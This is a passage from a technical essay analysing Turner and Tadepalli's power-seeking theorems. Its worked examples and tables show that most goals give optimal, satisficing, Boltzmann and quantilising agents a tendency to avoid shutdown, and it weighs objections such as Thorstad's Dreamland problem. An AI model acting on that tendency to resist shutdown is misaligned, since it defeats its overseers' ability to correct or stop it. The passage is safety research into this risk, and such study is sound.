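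The theorem therefore requires that $\phi_i\cdot\theta\neq\phi_j\cdot\theta'$ whenever $i\neq j$ and both $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are in $L$. The $n$ permuted versions of $L$ then have no members in common, and since all of them lie inside $W$,

$$|W|\ \geq\ \Big|\bigcup_{i=1}^{n}\phi_i\cdot L\Big|\ =\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}|\phi_i\cdot L|\ =\ n\,|L|.$$

Nobody wants to check this condition goal by goal, so Turner and Tadepalli derive it from the structure of the option sets. They say that $B$ contains $n$ copies of $A$ if involutions $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_n$ map $A$ to subsets $B_1,\dots,B_n$ of $B$, and each $\phi_i$ maps every other copy $B_j$ to itself. Suppose two goals in $L$ did share a partner, so that $\phi_i\cdot\theta=\phi_j\cdot\theta'=\psi$. Then

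$$f(A\mid\theta')=f(B_j\mid\psi)=f(B_j\mid\theta)\leq f(B\mid\theta)<f(A\mid\theta).$$

The second equality holds because $\phi_i$ turns $\psi$ back into $\theta$ without disturbing $B_j$. But the same reasoning with the two goals exchanged gives $f(A\mid\theta)<f(A\mid\theta')$, a contradiction. This argument does not apply to the artificial rule because the rule's score for the apple changes when only death and the cherry swap utilities. After the swap, an agent that picks the best ending compares the same three utilities, reassigned among the endings, and chooses whichever ending now has the highest.

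Let the orbit have $N$ members. Since $W$ and $L$ do not overlap and $|W|\geq n|L|$, we have $N\geq|W|+|L|\geq(n+1)|L|$, so at most $1/(n+1)$ of the orbit favours $A$. The rest, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the orbit, scores $B$ at least as high as $A$. This share is at least a half with one copy, two-thirds with two, and 99% with 99.

The guaranteed ratio depends on how many whole copies of the smaller set fit into the larger one. If one move leads to two endings and another to seven, three copies of the pair fit into the seven with one ending left over, so the theorem guarantees a ratio of at least three to one. When all nine utilities differ, the actual ratio for an agent that picks the best ending is seven to two, or 3.5 to one.

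### Shutdown in the two-room environment

In the environment with two rooms and a shutdown state $\varnothing$, Corollary 6.14 guarantees that avoiding shutdown is average-optimal for at least half of every orbit. The agent can stay forever at three other states, $\ell_1$, $r_1$ and $r_2$. Swapping $\varnothing$ with each of them gives three involutions.

As in the corollary, each swap turns a goal for which only shutdown is optimal into one for which avoiding it is strictly better. The partners produced by different swaps cannot overlap. If swapping $\varnothing$ with $r_1$ in one goal gave the same result as swapping $\varnothing$ with $r_2$ in another, each of the two original goals would have to give $\varnothing$ a higher reward than the other does, which is impossible. So $n=3$, and the guarantee rises from a half to three-quarters.

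The actual counts depend on the rewards in the orbit:

| Rewards on the eight states | Only avoiding shutdown is optimal | Only shutdown is optimal | Both are optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −2, −4, …, −128 | 30,240 | 10,080 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 4, …, 128 | 32,256 | 8,064 | 0 |
| one 1 and seven 0s | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| one 0 and seven 1s | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| all equal | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first row meets the bound exactly, so three-quarters is the best possible bound that holds for every orbit. In the second row the ratio is four to one, because alternating between $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ now beats shutdown whenever $\ell_2$ has a higher reward than $\varnothing$. With the negative rewards, alternating never beats both shutdown and resting at $\ell_1$, so it adds nothing to the count.

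### Ties

The last two rows of the table satisfy the theorem almost trivially. When an orbit contains no goals that favour $A$, the inequality $|W|\geq n|L|$ holds for every $n$, even if $W$ is also empty. Turner and Tadepalli point out that, by their definition, any set contains $n$ copies of itself for every $n$, because one can use the permutation that moves nothing. In that case the theorem reduces to $0\geq n\cdot 0$.

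Ties can be the most common result when an agent is easily satisfied. Suppose that Pac-Man's endings have utilities 10, 5 and 0, and that he picks at random among the endings worth at least 3. If death is worth 0, he always picks a fruit. If death is worth 5 or 10, he picks death or the one acceptable fruit with equal probability. So two of the six assignments favour living, none favours dying and four are tied. Turner and Tadepalli write that two-thirds of the assignments strictly favour living under each of the decision rules they tabulate, including this satisficing rule, but the share here is one-third.

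The $n/(n+1)$ bound counts goals for which $B$ does at least as well as $A$, so it sets no minimum on the share for which $B$ does strictly better. In the two-room environment, avoiding shutdown is among the best options for at least three-quarters of the goals in every orbit, but when shutdown is equally good, the agent's choice depends on how it breaks ties.

### Comparisons that go round in a circle

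The relation also ignores the size of each preference, so a goal that barely favours $B$ offsets one that strongly favours $A$. As a result, with more than two option sets, the pairwise results can contradict each other if one reads them as a ranking. This goes further than Turner and colleagues' earlier warning that pairwise results need not hold jointly.

A counterexample from the online discussion of the 2022 paper shows this with a three-by-three table. Each row gives the scores of one option, and the targeting parameter has three settings, which form a single orbit.

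| | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option $a$ | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Option $b$ | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Option $c$ | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Option $a$ beats $b$ under settings 2 and 3, $b$ beats $c$ under settings 1 and 3, and $c$ beats $a$ under settings 1 and 2. So $a\geq^2_{\text{most}}b\geq^2_{\text{most}}c\geq^2_{\text{most}}a$, while none of the three relations holds in reverse. Only setting 3 puts the options in the order $a$, $b$, $c$. In each of the three pairings, the option that wins more often wins twice by 1 and loses once by 2. These margins cancel, but counting wins ignores them. Majority voting has the same problem, which Condorcet described in the eighteenth century.

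Ordinary expected utilities can also produce a circle. Suppose Pac-Man can choose between three doors. The first leads to the cherry with probability 2/3 and the apple with probability 1/3, the second to the apple with probability 2/3 and death with probability 1/3, and the third to death with probability 2/3 and the cherry with probability 1/3. Let the three endings have utilities 10, 9 and 2 in some order, so their average is 7. The first door's expected utility minus the second's equals the cherry's utility minus 7, so the first door is better when the cherry has utility 10 or 9, which happens in four of the six assignments. Similarly, the second door beats the third in four assignments, and the third beats the first in four. With utilities 10, 3 and 2, the circle runs the other way, so none of these comparisons holds in every orbit.

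*Natural Abstraction* (2023), an Alignment Forum post that adapts the power-seeking theorems, gives a cycle among ways for an agent to summarise its observations. The agent always acts optimally given its summary, and the goals are all the ways of assigning the utilities 3, 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0 to six outcomes.

Circles of three cannot occur when the factor $n$ is above 2, except in the trivial case where all the scores are equal. If a goal does not score the three options equally, at least one of the three comparisons around the circle goes the wrong way, so at most two go the right way. Across the whole orbit, at most twice as many comparisons can therefore go the right way as go the wrong way.

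A large factor also makes it safer to combine results. Each comparison with factor $n$ fails for at most $1/(n+1)$ of the orbit, so if ties count as holding, $k$ comparisons all hold for at least $1-k/(n+1)$ of it. Ten comparisons with $n=99$ therefore all hold for at least 90% of every orbit, but two with $n=1$ may not both hold for any goal in an orbit.

Optimality for individual goals does not have this problem. For each goal, an option set scores 1 if it contains an optimal option and 0 otherwise, so with $n=1$ the relation only compares how many goals make each set optimal. Comparisons between these totals cannot form a cycle, and *Natural Abstraction* extends the result to larger $n$. POWER takes a range of values, so this reasoning does not apply to it. For the general case, Turner and Tadepalli prove only that one can extend a "most" statement at either end by a comparison that holds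 for every goal. For example, if $s$ tends to have more POWER than $s'$, so does any state that always has at least as much POWER as $s$.

### Adding up scores over the orbit

The proposed repair is to add up the scores instead of counting wins. For each goal $\theta$ one compares

$$\sum_{\theta'\in\text{orbit}(\theta)}f(B\mid\theta')\quad\text{with}\quad\sum_{\theta'\in\text{orbit}(\theta)}f(A\mid\theta'),$$

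and $B$ ranks at least as high as $A$ if its total is at least as large in every orbit. Since this compares ordinary numbers orbit by orbit, it cannot produce circles. The three options in the table each total 6, and the three doors also have equal totals, so the repaired relation treats them as equals. Adding scores across goals might seem to give too much weight to goals with large rewards, but all the members of an orbit contain the same rewards in different places.

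Containing a copy is still enough. If $\phi\cdot A\subseteq B$, then

$$\sum_{\theta'}f(A\mid\theta')=\sum_{\theta'}f(\phi\cdot A\mid\phi\cdot\theta')=\sum_{\theta'}f(\phi\cdot A\mid\theta')\leq\sum_{\theta'}f(B\mid\theta').$$

The second equality holds because $\phi$ only rearranges the members of the orbit, which does not change their sum. Here $\phi$ can be any permutation, not just an involution. For optimality, the relabelling must still leave the full menu unchanged. The cyclic relabelling in the earlier example of going north or north-east does not, because it would turn settling at $A$ into going straight to $C$, which the agent cannot do.

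*Natural Abstraction* connects these totals to probability. A group of permutations is a set that includes the reverse of each member and the result of applying any two members in succession. A distribution over goals is invariant under the group if no member changes it when applied to the goals. Such a distribution gives every goal in an orbit the same weight, so if $B$'s total is at least as large as $A$'s in every orbit, $B$'s expected score is at least as large too. Conversely, the uniform distribution on a single orbit is itself invariant, so an inequality that holds for every invariant distribution must hold for each orbit's totals. The repaired relation therefore holds exactly when $B$'s expected score is at least as large as $A$'s under every invariant distribution. Tarsney's condition that every reshuffling of the utilities be equally likely is invariance under the group of all permutations.

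The group can be much smaller than that. To compare shutdown with avoiding it in the two-room environment, we only need the swap of $\varnothing$ and $r_1$ and the permutation that changes nothing. If the distribution treats $\varnothing$ and $r_1$ alike, avoiding shutdown is at least as likely to be average-optimal as shutting down, however heavily the distribution favours rewards at $\ell_1$ or at the entrances.

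When the larger set contains several copies of the smaller one, the copies give a ratio of probabilities, but only for goals that don't make both options optimal. If a distribution over goals is invariant under all permutations of the eight states, the probability that only avoiding shutdown is optimal is at least three times the probability that only shutdown is optimal. The ratio can fail if ties are included. For example, a distribution that puts all its weight on a goal that rewards every state equally is invariant, but it makes both options optimal with probability 1.

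## Checking decision rules that do not maximise

The counting proof applies to any agent whose decision rule is retargetable from one option set, $A$, to another, $B$, even if the agent doesn't pick the best option. Turner and Tadepalli show that satisficers, Boltzmann-rational agents and many others have retargetable decision rules, including some agents that choose perversely or at random.

### Two forms of retargetability

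In the simple form, already used for a single copy, one permutation turns every parameter that favours $A$ into one that favours $B$. It assumes that the set $\Theta$ of parameters is closed under permutation, and it gives $f(B\mid\theta)\geq^1_{\text{most}}f(A\mid\theta)$, where $f$ is again the probability that the rule picks something from a set.

In the $n$-fold version, $\Theta$ need not contain every permuted parameter, and the permutations can differ between orbits. Each orbit needs $n$ permutations, each of which turns every member favouring $A$ into a member of $\Theta$ that favours $B$. Different permutations must never produce the same parameter, even from different members. Theorem 3.6 then gives $f(B\mid\theta)\geq^n_{\text{most}}f(A\mid\theta)$.

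A decision rule can be retargetable even if its parameter is not a utility function and nothing in the rule resembles a preference. In one of Turner and Tadepalli's examples, a Pac-Man agent is steered by a whole number from 1 to 6. The agent dies if the number is 1 and survives otherwise. Swapping 1 with each of the other numbers gives five different numbers for which the agent survives, so the rule is 5-fold retargetable.

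### A test for decision rules

Checking these definitions goal by goal is impractical, but the two conditions in the earlier proof about copies supply a shorter test. The condition about adding options holds for any probability, so the work lies in the one about relabelling, where an inequality is enough. If the involutions $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_n$ produce the copies of $A$ in $B$ and map the agent's full menu $C$ to itself, the rule needs

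$$f(A\mid u)\leq f(\phi_i\cdot A\mid\phi_i\cdot u)$$

for every utility function $u$. With several copies, each $\phi_i$ must also leave the probability of every other copy unchanged when it permutes the utilities.

The inequality allows rules biased towards the larger set, which the exact equality in the earlier proof did not. For example, suppose Pac-Man adds 3 to the utility of each fruit and then picks the option with the highest total. If he still chooses death, swapping the utilities of death and the cherry makes him choose the cherry, by a larger margin. Adding 3 to death's utility instead breaks the condition. If the utilities before the bonus are 5 for death, 7 for the cherry and 0 for the apple, he chooses death both before and after the swap.

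### Six rules and three endings

Suppose the agent chooses from a finite menu of lotteries over outcomes, and write $x^\top u$ for the expected utility of the lottery $x$. Turner and Tadepalli's list includes these rules:

- A maximiser picks the option with the highest expected utility, and chooses at random if several tie.
- A minimiser picks the option with the lowest.
- A Boltzmann-rational agent picks $x$ with probability proportional to $e^{x^\top u/T}$. The temperature $T$ sets how random it is, from nearly optimal at low temperatures to nearly uniform at high ones.
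- A satisficer picks at random among the options worth at least a threshold $t$.
- A best-of-$k$ agent draws $k$ options at random from the menu, with repeats allowed, and takes the best of them.
- A quantiliser ranks the options by expected utility and draws from the top fraction $q$ of a base distribution, which here is uniform over the menu.

All six pass for the same reason. If $P_\phi$ is the matrix that carries out the permutation $\phi$, then

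$$(P_\phi x)^\top(P_\phi u)=x^\top u,$$

so relabelling a lottery and its utilities together leaves its expected utility unchanged. None of these rules uses any other information about an option. The random draws cause no trouble either, since they are uniform over a menu that $\phi$ maps to itself.

The table shows the results of applying the rules to Pac-Man's three endings, with utilities 10, 5 and 0. These utilities can be assigned to the endings in six ways, but only death's utility affects the chance of survival, so each column of probabilities covers two assignments. The last column gives the number of assignments for which survival is more likely than death, less likely, and equally likely.

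| Rule | Survival if death is worth 10 | If worth 5 | If worth 0 | Likelier / less likely / equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 / 2 / 0 |
| Minimiser | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 / 2 / 0 |
| Boltzmann, $T=1$ | 0.007 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 4 / 2 / 0 |
| Satisficer, $t=3$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 / 0 / 4 |
| Best of 2 draws | 0.444 | 0.667 | 0.889 | 4 / 2 / 0 |
| Quantiliser, $q=1/2$ | 0.333 | 0.667 | 1 | 4 / 2 / 0 |
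| Random ending | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 6 / 0 / 0 |

The Boltzmann figures come from the weights $e^{10}\approx22{,}026$, $e^5\approx148$ and $e^0=1$. When death is worth 10, it has 99.3% of the total weight. When death is worth 5, the ending worth 10 has 99.3%. For the quantiliser, each ending has a base probability of 1/3, so the top half contains all of the best ending's probability and half of the second-best's. Dividing by 1/2 gives them final probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3.

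The satisficer's four ties are the known exception to Turner and Tadepalli's figure of two-thirds, and they depend on the threshold $t$. If $t$ is 0 or less, every ending is acceptable and all six assignments favour survival. If $t$ is above 5 and no higher than 10, the satisficer accepts only the best ending and behaves like the maximiser. If $t$ is above 10, no ending is acceptable and the formula gives probability 0 to every set, so it doesn't specify what the agent does.

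Two-thirds is right for every row if it means the average probability of survival over the six assignments. Across those assignments, each ending holds each utility equally often, so a rule that treats the endings alike must choose each ending equally often in total. If the rule always chooses something, each ending gets a third of the total, and the two survival endings together get two-thirds.

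### Every rule based on expected utility

Theorem A.13 extends the result to any rule whose probabilities depend only on the expected utilities of the options and on how many options there are. If $B$ contains $n$ copies of $A$, through involutions that map the menu $C$ to itself, then every such rule satisfies

$$p(B\mid u)\ \geq^n_{\text{most}}\ p(A\mid u).$$

The result also covers some strange agents. One might choose only among options whose expected utility is exactly 1, if there are any. Another might draw a random number and pick the option whose expected utility is closest to it. A third might flip a coin to decide whether to satisfice or to act as a Boltzmann-rational agent. The result applies to this mixture, and to other combinations of such rules, because they still depend only on expected utilities.

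The menu can be limited to the plans a planner knows how to carry out, even if others are physically possible. The theorem still applies to the planner's choice among those plans if they have the required symmetry, meaning that the known plans that keep options open contain copies of the known plans that don't.

Many real planners only approximate one of these rules. Turner and Tadepalli expect that, under mild conditions, if a sequence of rules converges to one with the "most" property, all rules far enough along the sequence have it too. The conditions would have to account for ties. If the limiting rule is indifferent between $A$ and $B$ for every goal in some orbit, approximations can slightly favour $A$ for every goal in that orbit, however close they are to the limit.

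### What the result owes to rationality

A minimiser pursues the worst outcome by its own goal. It favours survival in four of the six assignments, just as a maximiser does, because minimising $u$ is the same as maximising $-u$. An agent that picks an ending at random ignores its goal, and it favours survival in all six. So the tendency arises because $B$ offers more endings, not because the agent is good at judging what serves its goal.

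The argument requires the larger set of options to contain copies of the smaller set, made by relabelling the outcomes, so a longer list of options is not enough. For example, one move might lead to certain death while the other offers two lotteries, one giving the cherry with probability 0.7 and the apple with probability 0.3, and the other with those chances reversed. No relabelling turns certain death into a lottery. If the utilities 10, 9 and 0 are assigned to the three outcomes, a maximiser chooses death in four of the six possible assignments. When death is worth 9, for example, the better lottery is worth at most 7. An agent that picks among the three options at random still survives two times in three, because its chance of survival depends only on the number of options.

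Thorstad objects that we can learn little about how any given agent will behave by counting reshuffled goals. His example is someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Adding the options of blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 greatly increases the number of reshuffled goals that favour a crime, but does little to raise the chance that the person is a criminal.

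Adding options worse than the best one doesn't change what a maximiser with a fixed goal chooses, but it can change what other agents choose. At temperature 1, a Boltzmann-rational agent chooses an option worth 10 over one worth 5 more than 99% of the time. If there are instead 149 options worth 5 alongside the one worth 10, it will more likely than not choose one of the worse options, because $e^5$ is about 148.4. Similarly, if a satisficer with a fixed goal picks uniformly at random from one acceptable plan that involves shutting down and 99 that involve staying on, it stays on with probability 99%.

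Thorstad's example still applies to some satisficers. With his values and a threshold of 0, a satisficer would help the old lady however many crimes were available, because no crime would meet the threshold. The number of options affects a satisficer's choice only when the plans that need power are good enough by its own goal. Many of those plans would be good enough if the goal measures only whether a task is completed, but they might not be if it also penalises harm.

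### Random endings and random actions

If even a random chooser tends to survive, the argument may seem to prove too much, because nobody expects a robot that moves at random to gather resources or resist being switched off.

Choosing an outcome at random is very different from acting at random. Turner and Tadepalli compare the two to driving to a randomly chosen destination and randomly turning the steering wheel. Suppose Pac-Man must take nine correct turns, each a choice between two directions, before a tenth turn takes him to the cherry or the apple. Any earlier mistake leads to the ghost. If he flips a coin at every turn, he survives with probability 1/512, or about 0.2%. If he picks one of the three endings at random and then navigates to it, he survives with probability 2/3.

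The two results are connected because, when many outcomes require the same careful preparation, an agent that can aim for an outcome will usually carry out that preparation, and one that acts at random usually won't. So the theorem doesn't require the agent to choose outcomes well, but it does assume that the agent, even if it is a satisficer or a minimiser, can bring about whatever outcome it chooses.

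What the goal assigns value to also matters. Turner and Tadepalli discuss the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player begins on a platform and can go up, down, left or right, or jump. An agent that picks whichever first action has the highest reward will choose something other than going down for most reshufflings of those rewards, by a guaranteed ratio of four to one. If every other action is fatal, though, most reward functions over longer-term outcomes make going down optimal, because the agent has to survive to reach most of those outcomes. The same symmetry argument supports opposite first moves, depending on whether the designer reshuffles the rewards of actions or those of outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli consider agents that are retargetable only over actions less worrying, but also less useful in practice.

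### Rules that fail the test

The simplest rule that fails the test is one where Pac-Man always goes left, to his death, because no permutation of his utility function will make him go right. A rule where he always goes right satisfies the definition trivially, since no utility function makes him choose death. A rule can therefore be retargetable from $A$ to $B$ without being flexible, and a rule that fails the test is not necessarily safe in other respects.

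Imitation is a more practical case. An agent that copies what people did in its training examples does not use a utility function, so permuting utilities does not change its behaviour. How often it chooses from $B$ depends on how often the people in the examples did. Someone could still retarget it by replacing the examples with ones that show different behaviour. Retargetability is thus always relative to a particular parameter, and the result for reshuffled utilities does not carry over to reshuffled demonstrations.

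A quantiliser fails if its base distribution strongly favours the smaller set. Suppose the base distribution gives death a probability of 90% and each fruit 5%, while the utilities are again 10, 5 and 0.

| Top fraction $q$ | Survival if death is worth 10 | If worth 5 | If worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With $q=0.5$, death is the likelier result in all six assignments. With $q=0.1$, two assignments favour death, two favour survival and two are tied, so the two-to-one majority is gone. With $q=0.05$, the agent behaves exactly like a maximiser and the majority returns. In general, the probability that a quantiliser chooses from a given set is at most $1/q$ times that set's probability in the base distribution, so the strong protection at large $q$ disappears as $q$ shrinks.

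Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that the result still holds for a non-uniform base whenever each option in $B$ has at least as much base probability as every option in $A$.

A satisficer's way of choosing among acceptable options can also reverse the result. Suppose Pac-Man has the same threshold of 3 as in the earlier table, but chooses death whenever death is acceptable. He then dies in the four assignments that make death worth 10 or 5, and lives in only two. Theorem A.13 no longer applies, because his choice now depends on which option is death as well as on what each option is worth.

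### Making agents safer by optimising less

Under several proposals for safer AI, the agent does not push its goal as far as it can. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research organisation, introduced quantilisers for this purpose. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, describes a maximiser tasked with making money on the stock market that gives no weight to whether it causes a crash. Its utility function leaves out something its operators care about, and the harder it searches, the more likely it may be to find a plan that exploits the omission.

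*Embedded Agency* (2019) explains the appeal of quantilisers with a heap of apples. If only one apple in a large heap is rotten, picking at random is very likely to be safe, even if we can't vouch for any particular apple. Selecting as hard as possible for some imperfect sign of quality might leave only bad apples. A quantiliser picks at random from the actions that are good enough, which keeps extreme actions improbable.

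The theorems concern a different danger, that an agent will avoid shutdown under most goals. Suppose an agent can reach 100 endings, each with a different utility, and only one of them is shutdown. Averaged over every reshuffling of the utilities, a maximiser avoids shutdown 99% of the time. So does a uniform quantiliser, a Boltzmann-rational agent at any temperature, or an agent that picks an ending at random. Weaker optimisation makes the chance of avoiding shutdown more equal across goals, but the average stays at 99%.

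With a goal that ranks shutdown highest, weaker optimisation makes shutdown less likely. A maximiser would certainly shut down. A uniform quantiliser with $q=0.1$ would choose among the top ten of 100 endings and shut down with probability 10%, and a random chooser would do so with probability 1%. Similarly, in the Pac-Man example, the maximiser favours survival for four of the six assignments, but the Boltzmann-rational agent favours it for all six once the temperature is above about 10.4, and the uniform quantiliser does so once $q$ exceeds 2/3.

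This does not refute the case for avoiding extreme plans. A quantiliser may well be less likely than a maximiser to crash the stock market. But it chooses at random from a set of plans, and if most of them require it to keep itself running, it will probably do so.

An older worry is that a satisficer able to rewrite itself might become a maximiser, as Stuart Armstrong argued in 2011 in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. A maximiser of the same utility function would do at least as well as the satisficer, so becoming or building one will often be good enough to reach the satisficer's target. If that is simpler than working out a detailed plan, the satisficer may well do it.

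A reader of the post gave an example in which a satisficer can reach its target only by becoming a maximiser. Sally wants an expected 9 paperclips. A coin toss will give her either 8 paperclips or an offer of 9, which she can refuse and receive 10 instead. If she remains a satisficer, she will accept the 9, so her expected number before the toss is only 8.5. If she becomes a maximiser, she will hold out for 10, which raises the expected number to 9. Another reader pointed out that a satisficer could get the same result without changing its decision rule, by choosing a whole strategy in advance, including the refusal. Turner and Tadepalli's satisficers can do this when the options they choose from are the results of whole policies.

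Outside such cases, Armstrong's argument shows that a satisficer would find becoming a maximiser acceptable, but not that it would prefer this to other acceptable plans. Another commenter observed that a satisficer isn't well defined until someone specifies how it chooses among plans that are good enough, and that a safe satisficer may be possible with the right rule. Turner and Tadepalli have it choose uniformly at random, which is why the number of plans matters so much. Their result holds if most of the acceptable plans require the agent to keep its options open, even if the agent never rewrites itself.

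One way to use this freedom is to have the agent shut down whenever shutting down is good enough. That helps only if the goal makes shutdown acceptable, which is often not the case for a robot with an unfinished task. Another way is to give a quantiliser a base distribution that favours modest plans, perhaps one built from human behaviour. The protection then comes from the base distribution, and *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where to get a trustworthy one.

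The base distribution has to be safe among the plans people would actually use, not just on average. Suppose 98% of its probability is on plans that achieve nothing of interest, 0.5% on useful plans that need no special power, and 1.5% on useful plans that do. A single draw has only a 1.5% chance of producing a power-seeking plan. But if the operators keep drawing until they get a useful plan, the chance that it seeks power is 75%.

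A bias towards modest behaviour also limits what an agent can do. People want to give one system many different tasks, so they want to be able to change the outcomes it brings about by changing its goal. An imitator is harder to redirect like this, and it may be unable to do things that nobody in its examples could do. Making a rule less retargetable can therefore make the agent less useful as well as less dangerous.

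## Deciding which outcomes and goals are counted

Reshuffling a goal requires a list of the outcomes it assigns value to. The list had three endings in the Pac-Man example and eight states in the example of two rooms with a shutdown state. A different list can greatly strengthen the tendency to keep options open, remove it or reverse it. The simplest form of the theorems also counts every reshuffled goal, even though most of them are goals nobody would give a machine.

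### Actions, observations and states

Turner illustrates how much the list matters with an agent that sees an image of four pixels and flips one of them at each step. If it flips pixel 1 first, it "dies", which means that its later moves no longer change the image. If it flips pixel 2 first, it keeps control. With three steps in all, the first move leaves open the following numbers of outcomes:

| The goal assigns value to | Outcomes left after dying | Outcomes left after flipping pixel 2 | Guaranteed ratio for surviving |
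|---|---|---|---|
| The whole history, including the agent's own actions | 16 | 16 | 1 to 1 |
| The sequence of images | 1 | 16 | 16 to 1 |
| The final state | 1 | 7 | 7 to 1 |

An agent that flips pixel 2 has two more moves with four choices each, so it can produce 16 different sequences of images. Some of these sequences end in the same image. For example, the agent can flip pixels 3 and 4 in either order and get the same result. There are therefore only seven final images. The last row is for an average-optimal agent that stays in its final state forever.

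Over 50 steps, the ratio rises to $4^{49}$ to one, or about $3\times10^{29}$ to one, for sequences of images, but only to eight to one for final states. Turner gives 16 to one for final states, counting every setting of the four pixels. But the agent must flip exactly one pixel at each step, so after 50 steps an even number of pixels differ from the starting image, and only eight settings are possible. Turner calls the tendency strong for goals over observation histories, moderate for rewards over states, and absent for goals over histories that include the agent's own actions.

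It is absent in the last case because a dead agent can still choose moves, though they have no effect, and a goal over whole histories can value one series of these moves above another. We can pair each history that begins with dying with the history that begins with flipping pixel 2 and continues with the same two moves. If we swap the utilities within each pair, every goal that made dying strictly better now makes flipping pixel 2 strictly better, and vice versa. Every orbit therefore contains equal numbers of both kinds of goal. Turner concludes that optimal behaviour for such goals tends to look like random twitching.

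One reader found this puzzling, since many goals over whole histories ignore the actions and so work just like goals over sequences of images. Such a goal gives all 16 ways of being dead the same utility, because the images are the same. After the swap, those 16 ways can have different utilities, depending on the agent's useless moves, so the goal no longer ignores actions. If we count only goals that ignore actions, we can't use the swap to balance them, and the 16-to-one majority for survival returns.

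The tendency can therefore depend on a small design choice. It disappears if the agent's camera also shows its last move, even after it dies, because the 16 ways of being dead then look different from one another. Some proposals for safer AI deliberately put the value on actions. An approval-directed agent, for example, picks the action its overseer would rate most highly, instead of searching for the best future. Counting reshuffled goals gives no reason to expect such an agent either to avoid shutdown or to accept it.

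Chess engines show a similar effect when they look further ahead. Programmers have given an engine a random evaluation function, which assigns an arbitrary value to each position, and had it play against itself at different search depths. When it looked only one move ahead, the engine picked a legal move at random. But deeper searches consistently beat shallower ones and tended to choose moves that gave the engine's pieces more mobility. When values are arbitrary, a move that leads to more positions is more likely to lead to one with a high value.

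### The Dreamland problem

Thorstad changes the environment instead of the kind of goal. In his Dreamland problem, a large network of states called Dreamland replaces the shutdown state of the two-room environment. The agent can get from any Dreamland state to any other in one step, but it can never leave. Each state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of the options in either room. The theorem on optimal actions then implies that entering Dreamland is $\geq_{\text{most}}$ going left and $\geq_{\text{most}}$ going right, at every discount rate.

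Dreamland needs only three states if the agent can also stay where it is, because swapping them with $r_0$, $r_1$ and $r_2$ turns every future in the right room into a future in Dreamland. A larger Dreamland gives a larger majority. In the long run, an agent in the two rooms can spend its time only in $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$, $r_1$ and $r_2$, so a Dreamland of 100 states has space for 25 separate copies of both rooms' long-run outcomes. For an average-optimal agent, entering Dreamland is then among the best choices for at least 25/26 of every orbit, or about 96%.

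Thorstad presents this as a dilemma for Turner and colleagues. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland and stay there, the threat is easy to remove, because designers could teach their agents about Dreamland. They could instead say that a sophisticated agent would notice that the Dreamland states are all much alike and would value them similarly. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this answer, but he thinks it gives up the kind of argument that made shutdown seem unattractive. If agents treat a network of a hundred states much like a single state, the fact that shutdown is a single state is little evidence that they will avoid it.

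Turner had already discussed a version of this worry in *MDPs are not subjective* (2021). The objection is that what we draw as one state might really be a million states that look similar to us, and optimal policies would then tend to go there. Turner answers that the agent's implementation and the dynamics of the task determine the model. An analyst therefore can't redraw the states of an existing system at will, but this restriction doesn't apply to Thorstad's designer, who builds a different system.

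Accepting the first horn would give designers only a weak safeguard. If they reward an agent for making paperclips and then add Dreamland to its options, the Dreamland states contain no paperclips and are all worth nothing to the agent, so it has no more reason to go there than to shut down. The 96% comes from goals that value some dreams above others. Designers who could make an agent strongly prefer one particular dream could presumably also make it prefer shutdown.

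The second option is more promising, because outcomes can still be counted after merging those that must receive the same reward. Suppose a goal can reward being asleep but must reward every dream equally. All 100 Dreamland states then count as one outcome. If each state in the rooms can still have its own reward, staying out of Dreamland has the same three-quarters guarantee as with a single shutdown state.

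But merging outcomes that share the same features can also remove the tendency. If a goal can only distinguish between being asleep and being awake, everything in the two rooms counts as one outcome too, and the ratio is one to one. So merging answers the Dreamland problem only once someone has specified which features a goal can depend on. Thorstad is right that the number of states proves little by itself, but he goes too far in suggesting that there are no outcomes left to count if the agent sees through Dreamland.

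### Goals that people would write

The set of all possible reward functions is closed under permutation, since it contains every reshuffled version of each of its members, but the set of goals that people might write almost certainly is not. People reward things they can observe and describe, such as eating dots in Pac-Man, scoring touchdowns in a football game, or solving a Rubik's cube with a robot hand. Reshuffling the rewards for eating dots would usually produce a goal that gives a high reward in one position and a low reward in an almost identical one, without any rule to explain the difference.

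Such goals are extremely long to write down, whereas a rule such as "one point per dot" takes a single line. If 1,000 states all have different rewards, there are about $4\times10^{2567}$ ways of reshuffling the rewards, and specifying one takes about 8,530 bits. Only a tiny fraction of reshufflings follow a pattern that allows a shorter description.

Full closure is unnecessary, as the $n$-fold version of retargetability already allowed. Let $D$ be the set of plausible goals, and suppose that $B$ contains $n$ copies of $A$ through the involutions $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_n$. For a decision rule that passes the earlier test for retargetability, Turner shows that it is enough to have

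$$u\in D\ \text{ and }\ f(A\mid u)>f(B\mid u)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \phi_i\cdot u\in D\ \text{ for every } i=1,\dots,n.$$

Whenever a plausible goal favours the smaller set, its $n$ retargeted versions must also be plausible. The usual $n$-to-one majority then holds among the plausible goals in each orbit.

The condition requires nothing of goals that favour $B$, so adding more of them to $D$ cannot violate it. Adding a goal that favours $A$ can, because $D$ must also contain that goal's partners. If no plausible goal favours $A$, the condition holds automatically.

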